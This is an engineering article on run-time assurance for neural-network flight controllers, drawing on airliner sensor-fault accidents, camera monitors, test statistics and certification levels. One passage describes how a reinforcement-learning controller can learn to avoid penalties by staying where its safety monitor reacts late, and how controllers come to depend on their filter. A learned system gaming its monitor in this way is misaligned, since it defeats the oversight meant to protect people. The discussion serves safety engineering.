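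The computers applied a range check to the angle of attack, but only after averaging the values. A result above 30 degrees would have put the aircraft in alternate law and removed the stall protection, but averaging had already brought the spike below that limit. Checking each unit's value before averaging would have caught the 50.6-degree spike. It might have missed the spike behind the second pitch-down, which was only 16.9 degrees in the simulation that matched that event. A dynamic consistency check could have helped with both spikes, since a real jump in angle of attack would have shown up in the accelerometers of the healthy units.

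Having several computers didn't help either. After the first pitch-down, an internal comparison found a fault in the computer that was moving the elevators, and another computer took over. It used the same logic on the same data, and less than three minutes later it commanded the second pitch-down. Switching to a backup computer is a poor response to bad data if the backup uses the same data. In an RTA system, the monitor and the recovery function can share this weakness because both rely on the input manager.

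Peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations had all missed the flaw. It affected an aircraft's path only once in more than 28 million flight hours, so ordinary testing had little chance of finding it. Testers have to feed the input manager deliberately difficult patterns, including faults that recur just as a timer expires.

Airbus redesigned the logic so that false data from any one unit can't affect it, according to the ATSB (2011) record of the safety issue. The maker of the air data unit also improved its self-test. The original design had a delay worth copying. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acted only after two seconds of high readings. The computers would not tolerate a spike for that long, so a similar fault could not have triggered the protection close to the ground.

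### Two frozen sensors: Lufthansa 1829

When Airbus developed the A330, it considered a case in which two angle-of-attack values are wrong by a similar amount and the computers reject the correct third one. It judged this extremely improbable. Something very similar happened on 5 November 2014 to an Airbus A321 flying as Lufthansa Flight 1829.

BFU's *Interim Report* (2015), from the German accident investigators, describes how two of the aircraft's three angle-of-attack sensors froze as it climbed through about 19,500 feet after taking off from Bilbao in rain. They stuck at roughly 4.5 degrees, a normal value for the climb. But the angle that triggers stall protection falls as the aircraft speeds up, and by Mach 0.675 it had dropped to 4.2 degrees, below the frozen reading.

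When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the protection became active and pushed the nose down. The aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute, although the co-pilot pulled the stick up to three-quarters of the way back. About a minute into the descent, the computers rejected the third sensor, the only one still working. The commander pulled the stick all the way back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet. From then on, the crew had to hold the stick more than halfway back to stay level.

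The crew exchanged text messages with technicians on the ground, who worked out that two sensors had probably frozen. Almost an hour after the descent, the crew switched off one of the air data units. This put the aircraft in alternate law and removed the stall protection, and the autopilot worked again. Nobody was hurt.

Voting among three sensors is weak here because it assumes that they fail independently, and identical sensors flying through the same cold, wet air may not. A working sensor's reading changes as an aircraft climbs, turns and accelerates, so a dynamic check that looked for a constant reading would have had about seven minutes to find the fault. The crew made a similar check by hand when they used a table of pitch and engine power to confirm that the indicated airspeed was right.

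Airbus's immediate remedy was an emergency procedure in which the crew switches off two of the three air data units. EASA made it mandatory on 9 December 2014. A later EASA directive, *Navigation* (2015), required the sensors to be replaced. A US Department of Transportation rule added inspections and a test of the sensors' heating. The procedure works because a pilot can fly the aircraft without the protection. An aircraft flown by a neural network would instead need a recovery that doesn't use angle of attack, such as holding a fixed pitch and power.

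### One sensor with too much authority: the 737 MAX

The worst accidents involved the Boeing 737 MAX and its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down at high angles of attack. Boeing added MCAS to make the controls feel right to the pilot as the aircraft approached a stall, so it was not strictly envelope protection. But like a monitor with a recovery function, it checked for a dangerous condition and responded without pilot input.

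The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but its automatic trim software, MCAS, used only one of them on each flight. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesian investigators concluded that a repair shop had miscalibrated it. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the crew countered it more than 20 times before losing control. All 189 people on board died. In March 2019, one sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 jumped to about 75 degrees soon after take-off while the other read about 15. MCAS again pushed the nose down, and all 157 people on board died.

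MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees each time it activated, and it could activate again five seconds after the pilot stopped correcting it. An earlier version could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees at a time and also required a high load factor to activate. The load-factor requirement was a simple cross-check, because a faulty angle-of-attack sensor doesn't raise the load factor. Boeing dropped the requirement when it extended MCAS to lower speeds, where an aircraft can approach a stall without a high load factor.

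The FAA let the aircraft return to service in November 2020 with new software. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once for each high reading, and it can't push the nose down harder than the pilot can counter by pulling on the control column.

Two sensors can be used to detect a disagreement, but not to tell which one is wrong. That is acceptable for MCAS because pilots can fly the 737 MAX without it. An RTA system that must keep supervising a learned controller needs a third source, which could be an estimate calculated from other measurements. The limits on MCAS's authority are just as relevant, because even a well-checked input will sometimes be wrong. A designer should therefore ask how much damage the recovery could do if it started in normal flight, and what would happen if it kept repeating.

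### A fault inside the computer: the A320 in 2025

Checks at the input can't protect data that change later, inside the computer, which appears to be what made the A320 vulnerable. On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command from the crew. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigation bureau BEA, reports that the event lasted four to five seconds and probably occurred as control passed between the aircraft's elevator and aileron computers (ELACs). The autopilot stayed on and corrected the path. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people had minor injuries, according to the US investigators' account on the records site NTSB Reports (2025).

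Airbus found that one type of ELAC was vulnerable to solar flares when running software version L104, according to a company alert quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*. Radiation can alter values stored in a chip, and EASA (2026) warns that the resulting elevator movement could, in the worst case, overstress the aircraft's structure. The ATSB had considered a particle strike as a possible trigger for the Qantas fault but lacked the evidence to decide.

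On 28 November 2025, EASA ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next passenger flight. The order covered about 6,000 aircraft (ch-aviation, *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*). For many, the fix was essentially to go back to the previous software, which took a few hours at most (ch-aviation, *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*). Some older aircraft needed new hardware.

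The cause of the JetBlue event is less certain. The US investigators list the software's design only as a possible contributing factor, and none of the authorities attributes the movement to envelope protection. But the regulators acted on the vulnerability without waiting for investigators to determine the cause.

An RTA system defends against this kind of corruption by repeating checks after the input stage. The computer can use memory that detects and corrects errors, and two processors can compare their results before either one moves a control surface. The recall also shows why engineers can't update the monitor without repeating the safety proof, as they can when they retrain the network. A small change to the monitor's software can introduce a new fault into every aircraft that receives the update.

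### TaxiNet and monitors for camera images

The four airliner cases involve measurements that engineers can compare with a physical model. Camera images are harder to check because no formula gives the correct brightness of each pixel, and almost any picture would pass a range check.

TaxiNet, a neural network from a Boeing project, estimates from camera images how far an aircraft is from the centreline of a runway or taxiway. The estimate guides the steering. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes the RTA system that Collins Aerospace built around TaxiNet for a DARPA programme. The system has to keep the aircraft on the pavement without stopping it unnecessarily, because an aircraft stopped on a runway is itself a hazard.

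Collins measured the aircraft's position in other ways instead of trying to decide whether an image is good. The system has three position monitors and a fourth that checks the network's input.

| Monitor | How it works | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Adds up the velocity from the satellite receiver to get the distance from the centreline | Preferred source |
| Computer vision | Finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection | When the satellite signal is missing or its error is larger |
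| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations, starting from the best recent position | When both other sources are unavailable |
| Network confidence | Checks whether the camera image resembles the training data | When deciding whether to lift a slow or halt command |

A selector continually chooses the position monitor with the smallest uncertainty, which matters because the inertial estimate quickly gets worse. A constant error of 0.05 m/s² in the measured acceleration would produce a position error of 2.5 metres after 10 seconds and 10 metres after 20. The satellite estimate also drifts, though more slowly, so the system resets it whenever the vision monitor has a good view of the centreline.

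The system then issues one of three commands, based on the aircraft's current distance from the centreline and its predicted distance at the point where it would stop. "Normal" lets the aircraft continue, "slow" reduces its speed and "halt" stops it. Slowing down helps because halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. Collins generated the selector and the command logic from formal specifications, with a proof that both match the specifications.

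The team tested the system with deliberately badly trained networks. One had seen only morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another had seen only afternoon images and had to steer at noon. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These few chosen runs show that the switching logic can contain a bad network, but not how often it would miss a dangerous deviation or stop the aircraft unnecessarily.

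The network is still needed even if conventional monitors can find the centreline, because a monitor needs to detect only large deviations, whereas steering well requires a precise estimate all the time. Cofer questions whether designers can always build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. For taxiing they can, because satellite and inertial sensors measure the relevant quantity without a camera.

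The judgement about unfamiliar images also has a suitably small role, since it only helps decide when the aircraft may resume. The position monitors keep checking for deviations, so they can still stop the aircraft if the confidence monitor wrongly accepts an unfamiliar image.

### Flight tests of an input detector

Some hazards have no such alternative measurement. DLR, the German centre behind ALAADy, studied an air taxi that uses a camera and a neural network to check for people on its landing pad. A position sensor on the aircraft can't detect that the network has missed someone. DLR therefore monitored the conditions in which the network was working (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025, *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*). F3269's input manager protects the data used by the monitor and the recovery function, and DLR extended the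 idea to the data used by the complex function.

A network's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its designers intend it to work. This network's domain included heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 m/s and a camera pointing within 10 degrees of straight down. One monitor checked these conditions and the drone's location. A second checked whether each image resembled the training data by measuring its brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure related to contrast) and number of edges.

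In October 2022, the team made 12 flights with a six-rotor drone over mannequins and recorded 6,993 images. Some flights deliberately broke the operating limits, for instance by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. The team labelled 587 randomly chosen images by hand and compared the network's performance with and without the filter on operating conditions.

| | All flights | Only images within the intended conditions |
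|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of detections that were correct) | 74% | 96% |
| Recall (share of mannequins that the network found) | 51% | 87% |

The large improvement shows that the chosen limits matter, but its exact size depends on how many bad flights the team included, so it doesn't predict the benefit in ordinary service. The 87% figure matters more for safety, because the network missed 13% of the mannequins even in the conditions the team designed it for, and the filter gave no warning of those misses.

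Looking at several images in a row would help only if the misses were independent. In that case, the network would miss the same person in five consecutive images about once in 27,000 attempts. But a person in grey clothes on grey concrete may be hard to see in all five images.

For the last flight, the team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge measure never rose above 0.01, whereas it never fell below 0.1 on the flights within the intended conditions. A threshold between those values would have separated the two sets perfectly. However, this result covers only one kind of blur on one flight. A raindrop that hides only the corner where someone is standing might leave the edge measure almost unchanged.

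To judge several image properties together, the team used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a combination is:

*D*² = (*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ)

Here *z* is the list of an image's properties, μ is their average in the training data, and Σ describes how much each property varies and how the properties vary together. Suppose brightness and saturation usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.8. An image in which both are two standard deviations above average has a distance of 2.1. If one is two standard deviations above average and the other is two below, the distance is 6.3. Both images would pass separate limits set at three standard deviations, even though the second is much less typical of the training data.

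The designer still has to choose a cutoff. Torens and colleagues point out that a strict cutoff should improve the network's results but makes the network available less often. If a cutoff rejects 1% of ordinary images and the camera supplies 15 images a second, the detector rejects about nine ordinary images every minute, and the aircraft can't sensibly abort the landing each time.

DLR's tests also did not include automatic recovery. The monitors sent their results to an operator's screen and had no connection to the autopilot. They ran on the same onboard computer as the network, and the team left independent hardware out of the experiment. The monitor of operating conditions calculates height above the ground from a satellite-derived altitude and a terrain map. If either is wrong, the monitor can accept images taken from the wrong height.

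### Why such detectors can't give a hard guarantee

A geofence monitor supports a proof because the drone's position is directly related to the hazard. If the measured position is accurate to within a known error and the recovery works as modelled, the drone stays outside the fence. A detector of unfamiliar images doesn't support the same kind of proof, because the network can give a wrong answer on an image that looks ordinary, and a strange image may cause no error.

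The evidence for a detector is therefore a measured error rate. If a team tests 3,000 independent images that the detector accepts and finds no errors by the network, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.1% at 95% confidence. A camera running at 15 images a second records 3,000 images in 200 seconds, but neighbouring frames are so similar that this video provides far less evidence than 3,000 separate scenes.

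More data would tighten the estimate, but only for conditions like those in the test. That is a problem for a device meant to notice when conditions have changed. The team can add fog, glare and dirty lenses to the test set, but it can't include conditions that nobody thought of. On Qantas 72, even simple numerical data went wrong in a pattern that years of engineering had not anticipated, and images can go wrong in many more ways.

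These detectors are still useful because they can keep a network out of conditions where it performs badly, and they may give early warning of a failing camera. But a designer should not rely on one to catch every dangerous input, or shorten a trigger distance because of it. For TaxiNet, the safety argument depends on independent position monitors. For the landing pad, the designer would need either another way to find people, such as a different type of sensor on the ground, or a physical barrier that keeps them off the pad.

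## Test the safety system and the learned controller together

Developers who use run-time assurance have to show that the monitor and the recovery function work and measure how often the learned controller needs them. Poor performance on either count makes the aircraft less safe, and some problems appear only when the controller and the safety system run together.

### The case against testing by hours alone

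Suppose a developer wants to show, by flying alone, that a neural network causes a catastrophic failure less than once in a billion hours. If failures happen at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). To rule out a rate of λ or higher with 95% confidence, the developer has to fly long enough, without a failure, for that chance to fall to 5%:

*T* = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ

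Demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take about 3 billion flight hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to 4.7 billion hours. Retraining the network would restart the count, because the earlier hours were flown with a different controller.

With run-time assurance, an accident requires the network to need an intervention and the intervention to fail:

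accident rate ≈ rate of needed interventions × chance that an intervention fails

An intervention is needed if the aircraft would otherwise cross a predefined bound. Failed interventions include cases where one was needed but the monitor never triggered. If the network needs one intervention per 100 hours and one needed intervention in 100,000 fails, the accident rate is 10⁻² × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷ per hour.

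Testing these two numbers takes far less time than testing the accident rate directly, which would take 30 million hours to show a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. About 300,000 recoveries in a row without a failure would show that fewer than one in 100,000 fails. At four seconds each, as for the delivery drone, they would take about 330 hours of simulated flight. Interventions happen often enough to measure their rate in real flight. If ten occur in 1,000 hours, the true rate is below one per 59 hours at 95% confidence. The time saved depends on having an accurate simulator, since 300,000 simulated recoveries are weak evidence about an aircraft that behaves differently.

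### Why the controller's quality still matters

A controller that needs 100 times as many interventions raises the accident rate 100-fold, even if the monitor and recovery function are the same. The developer can compensate only with a much more reliable safety system, whose reliability takes more trials to demonstrate.

| Needed interventions | Accident rate if 1 in 100,000 fails | Failure chance needed for 10⁻⁹ per hour | Failure-free trials to show it |
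|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 10⁻⁹ per hour | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 per 100 hours | 10⁻⁷ per hour | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| 1 per hour | 10⁻⁵ per hour | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |

With one intervention per hour, the developer is back to billions of trials, and run-time assurance has saved very little testing.

A practical reason for the warning about repeated recoveries in the 2017 edition of ASTM International's F3269 is that they are unlikely to happen by chance. If interventions occur at random, on average once per 100 hours, about one in 20,000 one-hour flights will have two or more. An operator who sees two in one flight should therefore suspect a common cause, such as a network that keeps returning to the same limit.

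The formula leaves out two sources of accidents. The RTA system does not intervene against hazards outside its coverage. Unnecessary recoveries can also cause harm, as they did to passengers on Qantas 72, and their rate is often unknown, as it is for Auto GCAS. A complete estimate needs a separate term for each source.

### When failures are not independent

The calculation assumes that the chance of a failed intervention doesn't depend on which controller is flying. In practice, recovery is harder from some states than from others. Let *q*(*s*) be the share of interventions that begin in state *s*, and *f*(*s*) the chance that recovery fails from there. The overall chance of failure is then:

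*p* = Σ *q*(*s*) *f*(*s*)

The design of the safety system determines *f*, but the learned controller largely determines *q*.

Suppose the drone's recovery fails once in a million attempts in ordinary conditions, but once in 1,000 when the drone flies fast toward the fence with a tailwind. If 0.9% of interventions begin in the difficult conditions, about one in 100,000 fails overall. If a retrained network raises that share to half, about one in 2,000 fails. With the same number of interventions, the accident rate is then 50 times higher.

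A network can learn to do this without any malfunction. If its training rewards quick deliveries, it may learn to fly along the fence at full speed. Penalising interventions during training could make the problem worse, because the network can avoid the penalty by staying where the monitor reacts late or not at all. In simulation, developers can reduce this risk by also penalising every crossing of a bound, whether or not the monitor detects it.

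Recovery trials that start from randomly chosen states can therefore give a misleadingly good result. Testers should start many of them from the states in which the actual controller triggers the monitor, and should also search for the worst states, for example by training an adversary. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a safety filter for four-legged robots against an adversary that tried to make the robot fall, leave the field or collide. Testers could use a similar adversary to look for states from which a finished recovery function fails, though such states could still exist if the adversary found none.

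### A hazard analysis of a network behind run-time assurance

Some faults can make an intervention necessary and also cause it to fail. In their 2022 study of the proposed formation flight, Hobbs and colleagues used Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for such dangerous interactions. STPA covers component failures, which many older methods concentrate on, as well as accidents in which every component works as designed but the combination is unsafe.

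The team first listed five kinds of loss, from death or injury to missed test goals, and six hazards that could lead to them. They then drew a diagram of the commands and feedback between the network, the RTA function, the X-62A-style safety trips, the crew and the ground station. For each signal they analysed, they asked whether it could be unsafe to send it, not to send it, to send it too early or too late, or to send it for the wrong length of time. For each unsafe case, they identified possible causes and wrote a requirement to prevent them.

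Shared data is the most important interaction for the accident-rate formula. The network, the RTA function and the safety trips all receive the same report of the aircraft's position and motion. If that report is wrong, the network may steer toward the lead aircraft while the RTA function calculates that the distance is safe. Multiplying two separate probabilities would then badly underestimate the risk. The team requires the safety pilot to check the instruments against the view outside. An aircraft without a pilot would need an independent sensor to make this check.

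The RTA function doesn't account for jet wash, the turbulent air behind the lead aircraft, so a manoeuvre that avoids a collision could put the wingman into it and cause a loss of control. The team suggests training the network to stay out of jet wash, but that doesn't help when the RTA function has changed the network's command. Meeting the requirement again depends on the safety pilot.

Other problems come from the connections between components:

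- The network may stop sending commands. The RTA function then works from the last command it received, or assumes that the aircraft should continue its present manoeuvre.
- The RTA function may take too long to compute a safe command, so the command arrives after the aircraft needed it.
- Two components may use different units. If one sends a speed of 500 feet per second and the other reads it as 500 knots, the aircraft will try to fly 69% faster than intended.
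- Someone may switch the RTA function off and then on again when the aircraft is already too close to the lead or outside the fence, where the recovery may not work.

Testing each component alone could easily miss any of these. The analysis is early work on a hypothetical flight and gives no probabilities, so it can't replace the accident-rate calculation. But it does show which faults need their own term in that calculation.

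### Prove that the monitor's code matches its specification

A monitor is small enough that developers can mathematically prove properties of its software as well as test it. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes CopilotVerifier, a tool that does this for monitors written in Copilot, a language that NASA uses for experimental vehicles. An engineer writes a short specification in Copilot, and a compiler turns it into C code that can run on the vehicle. CopilotVerifier then proves that this particular C program behaves as the specification requires.

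The proof works by induction. The tool first shows that the program's memory matches the specification at the start. It then assumes that they match at an arbitrary step and shows that, whatever the next sensor reading is, they raise the same alarms and still match one step later. Together, these show that the program matches the specification at every step. The paper's example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures, turns the heating on below 18°C and turns it off above 21°C. Even this needs 5 small proofs for the starting state and 44 for the step, and an automatic solver handles them.

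The tool found several bugs in the Copilot compiler, including unsafe use of memory. In one case, the generated code returned 1 for the sign of zero instead of the specified 0. An error like this could matter in a monitor that uses the sign of a safety margin, because the margin is zero exactly at the edge of the recoverable set.

The team also verified a monitor that checks whether an unmanned aircraft stays far enough from other traffic. The main proof took less than a second. At NASA's Langley Research Center, verified monitors flew on drones and warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a satellite signal. Part of the evidence that these monitors would not crash or run out of time or memory still came from randomised tests rather than proof.

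The guarantee has limits that a safety case should state. It depends on the compiler that turns the C code into machine code. By default, it shows that the program performs the same decimal arithmetic in the same order as the specification, but it doesn't cover rounding. It also assumes that the code responding to an alarm, which would start the recovery in an RTA system, doesn't corrupt the monitor's memory.

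Above all, the specification can be wrong. A geofence monitor with a 57-metre threshold that doesn't account for wind would meet such a specification, and the drone could still cross the fence. The angle-of-attack logic on Qantas 72 had a design flaw, so code that implemented it perfectly would also have pushed the nose down.

### Train the controller with the safety system active

Proof can make the RTA system's interventions more reliable, but how often the aircraft needs them depends on how the controller was trained. In reinforcement learning, a controller tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts itself to increase that reward. Developers can leave the RTA system on during training to protect real hardware from the controller's early mistakes, but the controller may then come to rely on the RTA system to correct it.

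*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) tested this by training 880 controllers, ten for each combination of settings. The simulated tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The team tested each controller 100 times, with and without the RTA system.

In the docking tasks, the RTA system limited the spacecraft's speed, and the limit fell as the spacecraft approached its target. The table shows results for two-dimensional docking with one learning algorithm and full switching based on a set computed in advance.

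| Training | Steps with an intervention per run | Success with RTA | Success without RTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RTA, no safety penalty | 269 | 60% | 47% |
| No RTA, penalty for breaking limits | 1.0 | 67% | 68% |
| RTA, no penalty | 242 | 85% | 83% |
| RTA, penalty for interventions | 1.1 | 88% | 89% |
| RTA, with its corrections recorded as the controller's own actions | 371 | 0% | 0% |

The penalty was only 0.001 per step, compared with a reward of 1 for docking, but it cut interventions more than 200-fold. That figure counts steps, and one long intervention can span several, so the number of separate takeovers may have fallen by less. Success rates barely changed, so they would not have revealed the difference. Controllers trained with RTA but no penalty finished in about half as many steps as those with the penalty, probably because they flew at the speed limit and relied on the RTA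 system to enforce it.

Hamilton and colleagues found that controllers sometimes become dependent on the RTA system. When that system simulated its backup manoeuvre at each step, controllers trained without a penalty docked in 92% of runs with the RTA system on and 34% with it off. For controllers trained with the penalty, the figures were 73% and 46%. In three-dimensional docking, controllers trained with the penalty did equally well with or without the RTA system. Even under identical settings, some controllers became dependent and others didn't, depending on the random numbers used in training, so a developer can't assume that a second training run will turn out like the first.

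Overall, the most reliable method was to train without the RTA system and penalise the controller for breaking limits. The team recommends training with both RTA and a penalty when the controller must stay safe while it learns. This makes sense for a physical robot but is less necessary in a simulator, where a crash does no damage.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) found an even larger effect in *CBF-RL*. They trained a simulated robot to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, then tested it in 1,000 random layouts. A controller trained with a filter reached the goal 98.8% of the time with the filter on but only 38.7% with it off. A controller trained and tested without a filter reached the goal 51.4% of the time, so training with the filter had left the first controller worse at avoiding obstacles by itself. Training with both the filter and a safety reward raised the success rate to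 99.0% with the filter on and 92.7% with it off.

With the filter on, the two controllers trained inside it differ by only two runs in 1,000, which could easily be chance. With it off, one fails 61% of the time and the other 7%. Developers should therefore also test the controller in simulation with the safety system off, even if it will never operate that way.

Yang and colleagues also propose running the robot without the filter. Their humanoid robot walked around obstacles and climbed 30-centimetre steps without one. That is impressive, but their method had a 7% failure rate in a simple simulation, so it can't replace run-time assurance. The training method is still useful for a robot that keeps its filter, because the filter should intervene less often.

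Dependence on a safety filter does no harm if the filter is perfect, meaning that it blocks every unsafe action and no safe ones. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a controller can train inside a filter without taking safety into account and still eventually perform as well as one trained with the limits in mind. Wu and colleagues point out that this result is for a single agent and a perfect filter. Real filters sometimes fail, so relying on them carries a risk. Because the proof's definition of optimal doesn't penalize interventions, a controller could meet it and still need one every few seconds.

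Wu and colleagues extended the theory to two competing robots and tested it in a game in which each robot tries to reach the other's end of a small field. Their controllers beat those from eight other safe-learning methods over 3,900 simulated matches per pairing. The team stresses that this advantage depends on using the same filter in training and in operation. Changing the filter after training therefore puts the controller in conditions it hasn't trained for.

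*Learning When to Act* (2026) also found that controllers did better with the RTA system. In one variant, however, the RTA system intervened on 80.6% of the steps in a pendulum task, so a conventional controller supplied most of the actions. A system like that can look successful even though the network contributes very little.

Interventions can also become less frequent as training continues. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a filter made large corrections to a drifting car's planned path early in training and smaller ones later. The paper shows only three training episodes, but developers can easily plot the same trend for their own controller. If the intervention rate is still falling, more training may be an easy way to improve safety.

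### Retest after a model update

The 2021 edition of F3269 is meant to allow easier upgrades. These depend on the recovery proof, which still holds after the controller is retrained. The accident rate still changes with the number of interventions and the states in which they begin, although McQuinn and colleagues write that RTA works with any type of controller "without impacting the safety of the system".

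An update should therefore be cheaper to approve, but not free. What the developer has to repeat depends on what changed.

| Change | Evidence that should still hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New network weights | Proofs and tests of the monitor and recovery function | Intervention rate, states at takeover, simulation with RTA off |
| New trigger threshold or recovery manoeuvre | Tests of the network with RTA off | Recovery proof and trials, then the intervention rate |
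| New sensor that the network and monitor share | Recovery proof, if the sensor's errors stay within the assumed limits | Input checks, hazard analysis, intervention rate |
| Heavier aircraft or different brakes | Proof that the monitor's code matches its specification, if the specification is unchanged | Recovery model and trials, trigger threshold, intervention rate |

When the network weights change, the developer can start by running the old and new versions through the same simulated flights. If the new version triggers the monitor at higher speeds or in stronger winds, the developer should run more recovery trials from those states. If both versions trigger it in similar states, the earlier 300,000 trials still apply.

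A large rise in the intervention rate can be detected in a few hours of flight. If the old network needed one intervention per 100 hours and the new one needs one per hour, ten hours of flying should produce about ten interventions instead of probably none. Detecting a doubling takes much longer. In 1,000 hours, the old network would need about 10 interventions and the new one about 20. If the developer rejects any update with 16 or more interventions in that time, they will reject one that doubles the rate 84% of the time and one that leaves it unchanged 5% of the time.

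Many developers retrain the controller too often to fly 1,000 hours on each version. They could screen each version in simulation, release it to a few aircraft first and keep counting interventions in service. The operator should decide in advance how many interventions would require going back to the previous version, because each one is easy to explain away after it happens.

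## Decide the assurance levels and win the regulator's acceptance

To get an aircraft approved, the developer needs good test results and must also agree with the aviation authority on how rigorously to develop each component, and on whether a certified monitor can replace evidence about the neural network it supervises. The monitor's assurance level is fairly easy to work out, but it is harder to agree on the network, and the European and American authorities approach it differently.

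### The level depends on the job

Once a safety assessment has set a function's DAL, engineers assign levels to the hardware and software items that perform it. An item can have a lower level than the function if the function would fail only when several independent items failed together. This rule allowed the runway sign reader to use two DAL D networks in a DAL C system.

F3269 leaves the levels to this assessment. Nagarajan and colleagues, who revised the standard, expect the developer to first find the level that the complex function's job needs, and then give the RTA components the same level. If the job needs DAL A, so do the input manager, the safety monitor, the RTA switch and the recovery function. This makes sense because these components now have to prevent the accident that an error in the network could cause.

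Suppose a neural network steers a large unmanned cargo aircraft over a town. The safety assessment assigns the steering function DAL A because a loss of control could kill many people.

| Component | Certifying the network itself | Run-time assurance under F3269 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | DAL A, which is impractical | No minimum level |
| Input manager, monitor and switch | Not needed | DAL A |
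| Recovery function | Not needed | DAL A |
| Flight computers and actuator electronics that the recovery uses | DAL A | DAL A |

The developer saves the work of certifying the network, and can even use a controller whose maker won't release the source code.

Run-time assurance saves the most when recovering safely is much simpler than the network's task. The recovery function may fly less efficiently than the network, but it has to keep the aircraft safe wherever the network operates. If the aircraft can always circle and then land in an empty field, the recovery function can be fairly simple. But if the only safe option is to finish an approach in a crosswind, the developer needs a conventional DAL A landing system and may then have little use for the network.

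The rule also gives only a minimum, because a recovery that starts at the wrong time can do more harm than a failure of the function being monitored. Suppose a network only chooses the most fuel-efficient route, which is a DAL D job, but its monitor can open a parachute. A false alarm could bring the aircraft down on a motorway, so the monitor needs a higher level than DAL D. The false activations of MCAS showed how serious an unwanted activation can be. The safety assessment should therefore treat an unwanted recovery as a failure in its own right.

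F3269 also differs from ARP4754A, the general standard for developing aircraft systems. If a catastrophe would require errors in two independent parts, ARP4754A lets the developer assign DAL A to one and a lower level to the other, but no lower than DAL C. F3269 sets no such minimum for the complex function. A developer who follows both standards should ask the authority early whether the network needs DAL C, since meeting that level would require much of the work that run-time assurance was meant to avoid.

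The operator can sometimes lower the required assurance level by restricting where the aircraft flies. Nagarajan and colleagues give ALAADy as an example. An aircraft that stays over unpopulated land endangers few people, so its flight controls need less rigour than an airliner's. However, the low risk depends on the geofence that keeps the aircraft there, so the geofence has to be reliable enough to support the claim of low risk.

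### What learning assurance involves

EASA also wants what it calls learning assurance, which is evidence about how the developer trained and tested the network. Its concept paper on machine learning, Issue 02, defines this as systematic work to show that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The network must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, tolerate disturbances and generalise, which means performing well on inputs that were not in its training data.

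Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe the steps in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The developer defines the conditions in which the network will operate and collects data that represent them, with written requirements for completeness, accuracy and correct labels. The developer trains the network on the ground, freezes it, tests it on separate data and shows that converting it to run on the aircraft's computer has not made it worse. Records link each version to the data and training run that produced it, so an investigator can look for the origin of an error.

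The most difficult step is putting a number on generalisation. One standard formula, based on Hoeffding's inequality, is:

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(*k*/δ)/(2*n*))

Here *n* is the number of independent test cases, *k* is the number of trained versions the developer compared on them, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. If one network misreads 0.5% of 10,000 images, its true error rate is below 1.7% at 95% confidence. If the developer trained 100 versions and chose the best one using the same images, the bound rises to 2.4%, because one version may have done well by luck. This is a good reason to keep a final test set that nobody uses to choose between versions.

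Other formulas can give tighter limits, but all assume that the test cases resemble those in service. An error rate of 1% may be acceptable in a tool that advises a pilot, but it is far too high for a network where any error could cause a crash.

Engineers normally calculate failure probabilities for hardware but not for conventional software. For a network, however, EASA wants performance measures that let the safety assessment estimate how often each relevant type of failure occurs. These estimates suit the accident-rate calculation for run-time assurance, which depends on how often the network will require an intervention.

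### Can a monitor replace this evidence?

Hobbs and Li write that, until engineers can prove the properties of neural networks directly, run-time assurance is "the most likely near term path" to certifying advanced controllers. ASTM also presents it as an alternative to design-time assurance. On this view, if the monitor and recovery function are good enough, showing that the system is safe doesn't require evidence about the network's training.

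EASA gives the monitor a smaller role. Issue 02 accepts that developers may be unable to meet every objective for learning assurance and explainability (how well people can understand why a network gave a particular result). They can cover the remaining risk by monitoring the network's output and switching to a conventional backup, which is very close to the F3269 architecture. But EASA limits this protection to gaps in those two areas, so it cannot make up for a weak safety assessment or poor information security.

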